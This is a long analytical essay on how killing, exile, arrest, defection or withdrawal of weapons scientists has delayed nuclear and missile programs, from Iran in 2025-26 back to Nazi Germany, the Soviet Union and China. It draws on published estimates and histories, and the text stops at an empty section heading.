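The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and fought until a ceasefire in early April. The IDF (2026) announced that the first day's strikes had killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, and Reza Mozaffari-Nia, a former head. The strikes also killed the defense minister, who was responsible for SPND. On March 12, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that further strikes had killed leading scientists (Arab News, *Netanyahu says Israeli strikes have killed top nuclear scientists*, 2026). Later that month he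 claimed that Israel had killed two more (Defense Mirror, *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days*, 2026). The public knows much less about these victims' work than about that of the eleven.

### Official and expert estimates

Within days of the June 2025 bombing, Fortune (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had put the setback at a few months in an early assessment. The agency had found that most centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved some of its highly enriched uranium before the bombing. The White House rejected the assessment.

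US intelligence agencies later estimated a longer delay. In May 2026 Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters, citing unnamed sources, that before the June 2025 war the agencies had thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. After the strikes they raised that estimate to between nine months and a year. It had not changed after two months of war in 2026.

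That year is the total time Iran would need, so the setback is the difference between the earlier and later estimates. The difference is six months if we compare the midpoints of the ranges, and anywhere from three to nine months if we compare their ends.

The Institute for Science and International Security considers the damage much worse in its May 2026 assessment, summarized in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). It believes that before June 2025 Iran could probably have built a weapon in under six months, with a high chance of success. It now rates the chance of completing weaponization as low even over one to two years, because the strikes destroyed equipment and facilities as well as killing people.

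Israeli claims are less specific. Ambassador Joshua Zarka spoke of "quite a number of years." In November 2026 the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai also called the delay significant, but according to *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), he warned that Iran still has the resources to rebuild.

Iranian leaders deny that the attacks achieved much. In June 2025 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the strikes could not accomplish "anything significant," according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. In September 2026 an Iranian delegation told the IAEA's board that no amount of force could destroy the country's nuclear capabilities (Press TV, *Iran says US-Israeli attacks, assassinations cannot destroy nuclear capabilities*, 2026). The IAEA's chief had told reporters in March that he did not believe the war could entirely eliminate the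 program (Michigan Public, 2026). Both his view and the delegation's statement are compatible with a delay of several years.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A few months lost | Early view of the damage from the bombing |
| US intelligence agencies, May 2026 | 3–6 months before the strikes, 9–12 months after | Time to produce the fuel and build one bomb |
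| Institute for Science and International Security, May 2026 | Under 6 months before; success unlikely in 1–2 years now | Chance that weaponization succeeds in a given time |
| Israel's ambassador to France, June 2025 | "Quite a number of years" | Effect of losing the scientists as a group |
| Iran's supreme leader, June 2025 | Nothing significant | Overall effect of the attacks, with no stated goal |

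Only Zarka attributes a delay to the killings alone, and he gives neither a figure nor a method. The other estimates also include the effects of the damaged plants, the inaccessible uranium or both.

### Fuel, laboratories and people

Before the June 2025 strikes, almost all the work Iran had left to build a bomb was weaponization. The Arms Control Association estimates that Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs within a week, and could probably have built warheads within six months.

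After the bombing, making bomb fuel would take Iran much longer. David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, told Iran International that Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges before the June strikes and was no longer enriching uranium. Iran still owns about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment, but inspectors cannot verify where it is. The IAEA estimates that a little over 200 kilograms is underground at Isfahan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. Albright's institute estimates 265 to 287 kilograms, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Iran would have to recover some of this material, enrich it further and turn it into metal, and the surviving weapons scientists could work in the meantime.

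Suppose that Iran prepares the fuel and works on weaponization at the same time, and that the fuel now takes 10 months. If the attacks on scientists and their laboratories doubled the time needed for weaponization from 5 months to 10, Iran would still finish in month 10, as it would have without those attacks. We therefore cannot tell from the American estimate of nine months to a year whether the killings mattered.

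The agencies estimate that Iran would need at most 12 months to build a bomb, so on that estimate weaponization alone cannot take longer. If it took at least three months before the war, the killings and the wrecked laboratories together added no more than about nine. This rough upper limit depends on how well the agencies know the weapons team, though, and Slattery and colleagues list the killings among the reasons that the real setback may be larger than the estimates suggest.

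The 2026 war is a partial test because it damaged weapons work much more than enrichment. According to Iran International, the institute found that attacks in the two wars hit nine to 12 sites involved in making weapons, while the second war did no significant new damage to the main enrichment plants. The head of SPND was also killed. Yet the American estimate stayed the same. One explanation is that Iran was waiting for fuel, so weapons work could be set back without delaying a bomb. Another is that intelligence agencies can observe plants better than what a few dozen scientists know.

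Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst who led assessments of Iran's program, was not surprised that the estimate had not changed. He told Reuters that recent American strikes had not prioritized nuclear targets, and that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew. The institute replies that an unchanged estimate is inconsistent with the visible destruction. Satellite images show destroyed buildings, but estimating the delay in months requires knowing what was inside them and whether Iran has substitutes.

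### Whether know-how was destroyed

Albright says that "know-how certainly can be destroyed," though he accepts that knowledge cannot be bombed. He argues that the killings have made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. His institute adds that because the program was so worried about leaks, probably only a few people knew its latest work and how the parts fitted together.

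Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nonproliferation, took the opposite view in the Millennium Post report. He said that the blueprints remain and that the next generation of doctoral students will be able to work out the rest. Former senior intelligence and security officials also said in July 2026 that Iran retained the expertise to rebuild, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program* (2026).

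Fitzpatrick's view implies a delay that ends when the students catch up. Albright's implies that the next team may also make more mistakes, which would not show up in an estimate of how long a first attempt takes. A simple model illustrates the difference. Suppose a first bomb takes 12 months to build, each failure costs another 6 months to correct, and every attempt has the same probability *p* of working. The average time to a working bomb is:

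12 + 6 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* months

The average time to a working device is just under 13 months if *p* is 90 percent, 18 months if it is 50 percent, and 30 months if it is 25 percent. An intelligence agency could therefore be right that Iran needs a year to build a device, and Albright could also be right that a working one is much further away. The numbers are invented, and the model doesn't account for a real team learning from its failures. It also assumes that Iran would test. A government might not know whether an untested bomb worked, but it might still frighten its enemies with it.

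The ages of the dead support Albright's view. Iran halted its organized weapons program in 2003, so anyone who had joined it at 25 was at least 47 in 2025, roughly the age of the youngest scientist on Israel's list. Like the workers who had made Fogbank, a warhead material that the United States later struggled to reproduce, these scientists were aging and had few obvious successors. At least one had trained with a former Soviet weapons specialist who lived in Iran from 1996 to 2002, an opportunity young engineers today may not get.

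Under a 2003 plan, Amad's leaders placed related work in universities, where ten of the eleven scientists on the Israeli list held posts. At least two of them had supervised many graduate students. The students probably learned the physics and some of the experimental techniques, but fewer would have learned how to combine the parts into a weapon.

The scientists who were killed had never finished a bomb. They had valuable experience testing components and running calculations, but they had not designed dozens of warheads. The scientists who built the first American bomb had never built one before either. Losing the Amad veterans would at worst put Iran in the same position, but with better computers and far more published physics. A delay of several years is therefore possible, but a permanent loss of the ability to build a bomb is very unlikely.

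Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, takes a position between these two. He told Fox News in April 2026 that Iran would find new managers and scientists but that the experience of those killed would be hard to replace. He called the full effect on weaponization unclear, since outsiders can identify damage and deaths more easily than how they affect Iran's capabilities.

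### What Iran did next

The best evidence of replacement comes from Israel. On March 3, 2026, its military said it had struck an underground site at Minzadehei, on the eastern edge of Tehran, where Iranian scientists were secretly developing a weapon component. The scientists had moved there after the June 2025 strikes, according to Le Monde's *Israel Army Says It Struck 'Covert Underground' Nuclear Site in Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute also suspects the site played a key role in Iran's attempt to recover.

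If this is true, Iran had a team working on weapons again within about eight months of losing the eleven. Israel was justifying a new war, so it had a motive to show that Iran remained a threat. But the claim conflicts with the view that the first killings left nobody able to continue. It leaves open how good the team was and whether its members had worked with the people they replaced.

Iran may have done more weaponization work before the killings than inspectors saw. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that Iran quietly advanced this work as its conventional forces weakened in 2024, choosing to move closer to a bomb without racing for one. Younger scientists who took part would have gained experience that others missed because of the 2003 halt. They would also have worked beside the men whom Israel killed, and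 some may have learned enough to continue the work.

Iran's ability to train more people has suffered. The 2026 attacks damaged 44 scientific and higher education centers and caused about $1.9 billion in losses, a science ministry official said in Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026). One of the centers was the laser institute at Shahid Beheshti University, which had lost five professors on Israel's list. University officials said scientific work continued there despite extensive damage, according to Press TV's *Shahid Beheshti University’s laser institute continues scientific work despite US-Israeli strike* (2026). Both accounts come from state media, which has reasons to stress both the harm to universities and their resilience.

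There is less evidence on recruitment and fear, and nobody has published figures on how many Iranian scientists have refused weapons work or volunteered for it since June 2025. The state publicly honors the dead, as in Press TV's *National Elites Day* (2026), a tribute to scientists killed in both wars, and this may encourage some students to take up their work. Lamson expects instead that successors may be less willing to join a weapons project because they could be killed next. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns that some scientists may sell their expertise to other states or to armed groups, particularly if the government collapses.

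The Iranian government's interest in a bomb has probably grown. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said that if he could return to his time as defense minister he would support building one, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* by the Israeli research institute INSS. Israel killed Shamkhani in February 2026. By July, US intelligence agencies believed that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was more interested in a weapon than his father had been, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which cited the *New York Times*. In October, Sharifi's *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* reported that the elder Khamenei's death had weakened the political taboo on the bomb.

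An earlier decision to build a bomb can cancel a technical delay. If the killings lengthened the work from 6 months to 18, but the attacks led Iran to start two years earlier than it otherwise would have, Iran would get a bomb a year sooner. The scientists' deaths are unlikely to be the main reason for such a decision, since Iran also lost its supreme leader and much of its military command, and suffered two bombing campaigns. Estimates of the time to a bomb omit this effect because they measure only the time after a government decides to build one.

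### What could settle the dispute

Albright and Fitzpatrick both predict no bomb so long as Iran lacks usable fuel. Their predictions differ only once Iran has recovered and enriched enough uranium. A working weapon within a few months of that point would suggest that the surviving scientists had kept the skills they needed. Repeated failures, or a long delay with the fuel ready, would support Albright, but this evidence would be less clear because Iran might have decided not to finish.

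Several kinds of evidence could help show how far the killings set Iran back. The Amad archive records some of what the old team did in the early 2000s. If inspectors returned and could interview staff, they could ask how long a new team took to repeat one of those steps and how many of its members had learned from the scientists who were killed. Economists could also compare publications in the victims' fields with those in other Iranian fields, using the method they apply to sudden deaths among civilian scientists. Bombed universities and tighter secrecy would make that comparison hard to interpret, and published papers would leave out classified work. A scientist who left the program and talked about it could probably reveal more than inspectors' interviews or publication data.

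## Emigration, arrest, defection and withdrawal

States have expelled, jailed or recalled hundreds of weapons scientists and engineers, compared with the dozens of nuclear scientists they have killed. These losses are easier to study than killings because most of the people involved lived to describe their work and historians can now read many of the archives. The scientists' knowledge also survives, so another country or the same government can use it.

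### German physicists in exile

In 1936 an association of exiled German scholars circulated a list of academics who had lost their posts, including 129 physicists. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* (2018) traced 126 of them and found that 36 had gone first to Britain and 30 to the United States. The list included Hans Bethe, Otto Frisch, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, who all later worked on the atomic bomb. German universities dismissed 15 percent of their physicists, but that group had received 64 percent of all citations to German physics. This helps explain Waldinger's finding that the departments that lost them had still not recovered by 1980.

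The exile affected nuclear research almost at once. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Their colleague Lise Meitner had fled to Sweden a few months earlier. According to an essay from Oxford University Press, the Berlin scientists asked their exiled colleagues for an explanation. Meitner and her nephew, Frisch, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split.

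Frisch then moved to Britain. In spring 1940, he and Rudolf Peierls, another physicist who had left Germany, wrote a memorandum in a few days on how a uranium bomb could work. They seriously underestimated how much uranium-235 the bomb would need but got the essential physics right. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its findings helped persuade the United States to build one. Bethe went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

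The exiles brought their fear of a German bomb as well as their skills. Szilard helped write the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much on the bomb without credible reports of a German project. The Soviet Union also gained, since Klaus Fuchs, who spied for it at Los Alamos, was a refugee from Nazi Germany.

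Germany's uranium project began in September 1939 under the army's weapons office. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, put its staff at fewer than 100, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. In 1941 the army drafted ten young employees of the main physics institute, including almost all the doctoral students working on the project. The project cost about 10 million marks, compared with about 2 billion for the V-2 rocket.

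Walker argues that such choices mattered more than the loss of talent. In PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, he writes that a lack of "scientists, resources, or will" was not why Germany failed to build a bomb. When the army asked its scientists in the winter of 1941–42 how soon it could expect nuclear weapons, they said a bomb was possible in principle but would need great resources and could not come soon. The army therefore kept the work at laboratory scale. In 1945 British officers secretly recorded ten captured German scientists, and historians generally read the transcripts as confirming Walker's analysis, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*. In one recording, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, said that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men.

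Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, agree that Germany never started a bomb program but place more of the responsibility on the scientists. They calculate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, with a low chance of success, if a determined project had begun by about mid-1940. Germany lacked a working cyclotron, the machine that scientists then needed to make plutonium for study, and Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring one from occupied Copenhagen. But Popp and colleagues think the greatest obstacle was that nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of Frisch and Peierls's memorandum, so officials had no sound basis for committing large sums.

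The exile is therefore harder to separate from the funding decision than Walker's account suggests. Frisch and Peierls had trained in the same scientific tradition as the physicists who stayed, and exile gave them a reason to fear a German bomb. Popp and colleagues believe that the remaining physicists could have done the same calculation but never attempted it. If so, Germany mainly lost people who would have attempted it. But having the result in 1940 might not have changed much, because Germany had just defeated France and its leaders saw no need for an atomic bomb.

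Nobody can measure Germany's loss of scientists in months of delay, because its nuclear project never aimed to build a bomb and so had no completion date. The exiles clearly sped up the Allied project, though by an unknown amount. The United States tested its first bomb only a month before Japan surrendered, so even a short delay could have kept the weapon out of the war.

### Arrests of Soviet rocket engineers

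Hans Hellmann, a physicist on the 1936 list, fled to the Soviet Union, which executed him in the Great Purge, Stalin's campaign of mass arrests in the late 1930s. The purge also reached Soviet rocket engineers, most of whom worked at the Reactive Scientific Research Institute in Moscow. In June 1937 the government executed the institute's main patron in the army, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky. That November the secret police arrested its director, Ivan Kleimenov, and its chief engineer, Georgy Langemak, and executed both in January 1938. Later that year they arrested Valentin Glushko, who designed liquid-fuel engines, and Sergei Korolev, who was working on winged missiles and a rocket-powered glider. Korolev received a ten-year sentence and spent several months at a gold mine in the far northeast, where he nearly died.

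The work Langemak had led on small solid-fuel rockets continued without him. Soviet fighters fired the rockets at Japanese aircraft in August 1939, and the army first used the truck-mounted version, later known as the Katyusha, in July 1941. Langemak's team, like Walter Thiel's in Germany, had solved the main problems before losing its leader. Korolev's glider flew under rocket power in February 1940, 20 months after his arrest, so his absence delayed it by 20 months at most.

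The Soviet Union did worse with long-range rockets and had none when the war ended. Its first, a copy of the V-2, flew successfully in October 1948, six years after the German original. The arrests explain part of that gap, but the army had also preferred rockets it could use in battle soon, and the German invasion of 1941 left little money or labor for anything else. No prewar Soviet rocket project, including those Korolev worked on, had a budget close to the V-2's.

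Korolev was a prisoner for six years, so his personal absence could not have caused a longer delay than that. For about four of those years he worked on aircraft and rocket boosters in design bureaus that the secret police staffed with jailed engineers. The government freed him in 1944 and two years later put him in charge of designing long-range missiles. In 1957 his team launched the first intercontinental missile and the first satellite, using Glushko's engines. Iraq similarly brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from prison to work, which no government can do after a scientist is killed.

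The damage to trust may have lasted longer than the loss of skill. Interrogators had obtained statements from Glushko that incriminated Korolev, and in the 1960s the two men fell out over the engines for the Soviet moon rocket. They also disagreed about which propellants to use, so the arrests were at most one cause of the quarrel.

### The Soviet withdrawal from China

In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to help China develop nuclear weapons and promised it a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, attribute the offer to Nikita Khrushchev's need for Mao Zedong's support during a power struggle in Moscow. Khrushchev regretted the offer after China shelled a Taiwanese-held island in 1958 without consulting him. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership told China it was withholding the model, and in the summer of 1960 it recalled its specialists. By August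 23 all the specialists in the nuclear industry had gone home. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

Russian sources count 640 Soviet specialists who helped China's nuclear program, while a former Chinese vice minister recalled more than 1,000. The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear industrial projects, but only nine were complete in September 1960. Nine projects shut down entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. On others, Chinese engineers often had to start again because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

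China nevertheless tested an atomic bomb on October 16, 1964. One way to estimate the delay is to compare that date with the nuclear ministry's 1959 plan, drawn up after the Soviet Union withheld the model but before its specialists left. The ministry aimed to master the know-how in five years and to have bombs in stock in eight. If the five years ran from July 1959, when the government decided to rely on its own efforts, the test came three months after the target. The planners may have allowed extra time because they already doubted Soviet help, in which case the real delay was longer.

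American forecasts suggest a longer delay. A State Department memorandum from late 1960, published by the National Security Archive, gave 1963 as the most likely date for a first Chinese device. The test came nine to 22 months later, depending on the month in 1963 from which one counts. But the memorandum warned that a cut in Soviet aid could stall the program, so its date was not purely a forecast of China's progress with full help. By April 1962, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 13–2–62* (1962), intelligence agencies expected a test after 1963, "perhaps by as much as several years."

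These forecasts were based on little evidence. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, reports that American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were startled to learn that China had used highly enriched uranium. They had not believed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had been running long enough to make it.

The two comparisons give an estimated delay of between a few months and two years. That estimate includes the effects of losing equipment and blueprints as well as people. It also includes the effects of the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialization. The famine disrupted the whole economy in the same years.

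The Soviet leadership expected that withholding the model would not set China back much. In a June 1959 letter, it argued that China needed at least two more years to produce fuel for a bomb and would not need detailed weapons data until then. Soviet specialists had already lectured on how a bomb worked, though under orders to describe only a 1951 design. About 260 Chinese had also received training in nuclear engineering and design. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a "blunder" that came too late to stop the program and left Moscow without leverage.

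Historians disagree about how much China owed to this help. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* concludes that China did not depend on Soviet aid, citing two Chinese scholars who judged that the country was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 after the Soviets left. The two views are easier to reconcile if China needed the help to found its nuclear industry but could finish the bomb without it.

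According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Liu Jie, a senior official in China's nuclear ministry, understood that the Soviet Union would not share the hydrogen bomb and decided that theoretical work on it should begin before China's first atomic test. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic bomb.

### Soviet weapons scientists after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union raised the opposite fear, that weapons scientists would leave home and help other countries. Many were earning very little or waiting months for their pay. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists who were about to fly from Moscow to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. American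 programs also tried to open up Russia's closed nuclear cities and find Western business partners for their laboratories.

Scientists' answers to a survey suggested that the fear was reasonable. In the early 2000s, the American researchers Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so, but they may have had better prospects and more Western contacts to begin with.

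Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, points out that the feared mass exodus of former Soviet scientists to hostile states never happened, although many emigrated to the West. She also notes that programs to reemploy these scientists made slow progress, which makes it hard to credit the programs alone for preventing an exodus. In her view, Western governments worried about scientists leaving when they should have been watching foreigners who came to Russia to train. As recently as 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

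Few leaks of expertise are known, but some may have greatly helped the countries that received it. Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons specialist, trained at least one of the Iranian scientists whom Israel killed in 2025. He has said that his work in Iran concerned industrial diamonds. The *New York Times* reported in 1998 that Iran had offered former Soviet biological weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month, and that at least five had accepted.

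Russia could spare these people because its laboratories still employed many others with the same training. Its weapons industry did lose capability in the 1990s, but mostly because wages went unpaid, orders were canceled and suppliers closed. At least half of the first dozen test flights of the Bulava, a submarine-launched missile, went wrong between 2005 and 2009. Officials blamed poor manufacturing, and the government had also assigned the missile to a design institute that specialized in land-based missiles, so emigration was probably a minor cause.

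### What defectors reveal

When a scientist defects, a program loses both his skill and its secrecy, and one loss can be much greater than the other. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that carried out much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work in violation of a 1972 treaty. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and could manage without one director. But Pasechnik told the British that the program was far larger than Western governments had thought. In 1990 Britain and the United States protested privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Soviet sites.

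Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, helped host those visitors. He moved to the United States in 1992, changed his name to Ken Alibek and gave American officials a fuller account than Pasechnik had. He said the Soviet authorities responded to the first defection by trying harder to hide the program. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive work in April 1992. The defectors had made the program harder to deny, but the Soviet collapse four months before Yeltsin's order and the growing shortage of money probably did more to shrink it. Russia kept its military biological laboratories closed to foreign inspectors.

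The *Los Angeles Times* reported in December 2007 that a CIA operation known as the "Brain Drain" had been trying since 2005 to persuade people in Iran's nuclear program to defect. Fewer than six well-placed Iranians had done so, and none could describe the whole program. In 2009 Shahram Amiri, a researcher at a university with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia and later surfaced in the United States. He returned to Iran in 2010 and said that the CIA had kidnapped him, while American officials said that he had come freely. Iran executed him in 2016. Iran's enrichment output roughly doubled between early 2010 and 2012, so any loss of skill from these departures did not visibly slow enrichment. How much secret information Iran lost through them remains classified.

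Training more people makes a program less likely to lose a skill but more likely to be exposed. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1 percent chance of defecting over ten years, the chance that at least one defects is about 10 percent when 10 people know it, 40 percent when 50 do, and 87 percent when 200 do. The chance that all of them defect, taking the skill with them, is negligible in every case. A government can reduce the risk of exposure by telling each team only what it needs to know, but that makes the program more dependent on its coordinator, as Iran's reportedly was on Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

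### Losses before and after training

The best evidence on how much it matters whether local staff have finished training when foreign experts leave comes from China's steel industry. In *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) followed 304 steel plants that were to receive both Soviet machinery and Soviet training. Factory fires, railway accidents and interpreters who were slow to learn Chinese delayed deliveries and visits, and these delays had little to do with the plants themselves. When Soviet aid stopped in 1960, 98 plants had received machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

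Three of the plants were supposed to copy the same works in Volgograd. Baotou received both a blast furnace and instructors, and a visitor in the early 1960s found it making high-quality steel under systematic quality control. Tangshan received the furnace, but the instructors had to go home before they reached it. The same visitor saw workers there copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, which was still running on old domestic equipment.

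Across all the plants, machinery alone improved performance for about six years, but the advantage then faded and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Plants that also received training were about 20 percent ahead of the machinery-only plants in production and productivity within 20 years, and roughly 50 percent ahead after 40. Trained staff developed new processes and replaced the Soviet machines when they became obsolete. The figures come from official reports, which managers had some reason to inflate, but Giorcelli and Li found the same pattern in separate records of the technology that plants adopted.

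As with the German dismissals, such slow damage matters more to a country maintaining an arsenal than to one that wants a single bomb soon. A country that wants one bomb may manage with machines, blueprints and a lot of scrap, as Tangshan did.

Suppose a skill takes five years to learn from experts, and trainees learn at half speed without them. If the experts leave after one year, the remaining four years of training take eight, so the trainees master the skill four years late. If the experts leave after three years, the delay is two years. A program with two years of slack, roughly what Soviet leaders thought China's bomb designers had in 1959, would be delayed two years in the first case and not at all in the second. The half-speed figure is invented, and trainees who have never seen the work done may learn much more slowly.

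Egypt's rocket program lost its German engineers before Egyptians had learned to replace them, and it never recovered. China's nuclear program lost many more foreign experts, but only after they had trained local staff, and it had a bomb within about four years. Training was not the only difference, since Egypt could also buy Soviet missiles, while nobody would sell China a bomb. The German dismissals do not fit this pattern well because they began more than five years before anyone discovered fission. The exiled physicists could not have trained successors in bomb physics before they left, and they developed the subject in the countries that took them in.

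## What recruited scientists added

The exiled physicists gave Britain and the United States a head start on the atomic bomb. If a scientist's arrival can save a program years, losing that scientist might delay it just as long. Recruitment after 1945 offers a way to check this, because governments hired or seized thousands of foreign specialists, and some of the most important ones later left. The dates of their programs' achievements help show how progress changed when the specialists arrived and left.

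### German rocket engineers in two countries

In 1945 the US Army began bringing Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's technical development, and about 120 of his colleagues to Texas under Project Paperclip, which recruited more than 1,500 German specialists. For five years the rocket group had little to do except help launch captured V-2s and explain them to American engineers. In 1950 the Army moved the group to Alabama, where it designed the Redstone, a short-range missile that first flew in 1953. American industry could also develop missiles largely without the group. The aircraft company Convair built Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, which flew in 1957.

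The race to launch a satellite gives a rough measure of what the Germans added. Von Braun's group and its American partners launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on January 31, 1958. A separate Navy project, Vanguard, reached orbit on March 17, so without von Braun's group the United States would probably have had a satellite about six weeks later. That gap understates the German contribution, because Vanguard's engineers had also learned from captured V-2s. In September 1956 von Braun's group had fired a rocket that could probably have put a satellite in orbit if its top stage had carried fuel. But the government had given the satellite project to the Navy, which delayed the first American satellite by far more time than the Germans saved.

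The Soviet Union got few of the V-2's senior designers. Its best-known recruit was Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance specialist. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*, he led hundreds of Germans in occupied Germany whose main job was to produce a full set of V-2 drawings and restart production. By 1946 the line was producing flyable missiles. That May, Stalin signed a secret order to move all the missile work and the German experts to Russia. In October soldiers surrounded the homes of the specialists before dawn and told the specialists to pack.

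The Germans helped with the first Soviet V-2 launches in 1947, but the government never built the more advanced missiles they designed. Soviet engineers under Sergei Korolev took over the work, and most of the German rocket specialists had gone home by the end of 1953. Korolev's team launched the first satellite in 1957.

Germany took about six years to go from the V-2's first design to a successful flight, while the Soviet Union flew its copy less than three and a half years after Germany surrendered. If Soviet engineers would otherwise have taken as long as the Germans had, what they got from Germany saved them nearly three years. But that included drawings, factories and finished missiles, so the recruited scientists account for only part of the saving.

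### Uranium metal and the Soviet bomb

Estimates of the time saved are more specific for the Soviet atomic project. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) drew on intelligence research into about 400 German scientists and technicians. In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2000), Oleynikov, who worked at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, added Soviet documents and memoirs that the CIA could not have seen.

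The most valuable group was probably the one led by Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who had run uranium production for a German company. He and 13 other German specialists worked at a converted munitions plant in Elektrostal, east of Moscow. By mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of pure uranium metal a month, which the Soviet Union needed to fuel the reactors that would produce plutonium. The CIA judged that the group had probably sped up metal production by 6 to 12 months. The plant had nearly 10,000 workers by 1950, so the Germans contributed advice rather than labor.

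Some of that advice originated outside Germany. Riehl's group learned a better way to purify uranium by reading a report on the atomic bomb that the US government had published in August 1945. Another improvement came from a Soviet colleague who Riehl suspected was passing on stolen American data, although other accounts credit a Moscow laboratory.

German uranium mattered at least as much to the Soviet atomic project as German scientists did, and the Soviet Union would have had it even if none of the scientists had come. In May 1945 the main Soviet atomic laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide. Search teams in Germany found about 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough to start both the first experimental reactor, which needed 46 tons of uranium, and the first plutonium reactor, which needed 150. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, believed the find had saved a year.

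Adding Kurchatov's year to the CIA's 6 to 12 months would probably overstate the time saved. If the uranium had arrived a year later, Soviet chemists could have spent that year developing the process on small samples. Oleynikov concludes that German resources saved "up to five years," but he counts instruments and electronic parts as well as uranium and people. He also seems to rely partly on an American forecast that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build a bomb. It took four after the war, but part of the difference may be because the forecast was wrong.

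Espionage sped up work on the bomb itself, since Soviet designers followed American plans. The CIA found no direct German contribution to weapons or plutonium production. The secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, had asked the German physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build the bomb. Von Ardenne feared that anyone who did so would never be allowed home, and persuaded Beria to let him work on enrichment instead.

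German scientists helped repair the first Soviet enrichment plant and designed better filters for later ones. But the bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 used plutonium rather than enriched uranium, so even excellent work on enrichment could not have brought the test forward.

Outsiders can easily overrate the work of recruited scientists, as the heavy water project shows. The CIA reported that a group under the chemist Max Vollmer had probably contributed significantly to Soviet production of heavy water, which some reactors use. But Oleynikov found that contaminated ammonia had caused foam to fill Vollmer's plant in Norilsk, in the Arctic. The plant ran irregularly and at great expense until the government ordered it closed in 1962.

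The Soviet Union prepared to do without the Germans from the start. It assigned the same problems to all-Soviet teams, which received the Germans' data and seldom shared their own. It then kept most of the Germans away from secret work for about two and a half years before letting them go, so that their knowledge would be out of date. Nearly all had gone home by the end of 1955, and the program continued without them. The United States let its German rocket engineers become citizens and put von Braun in charge of developing the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

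### Qian Xuesen

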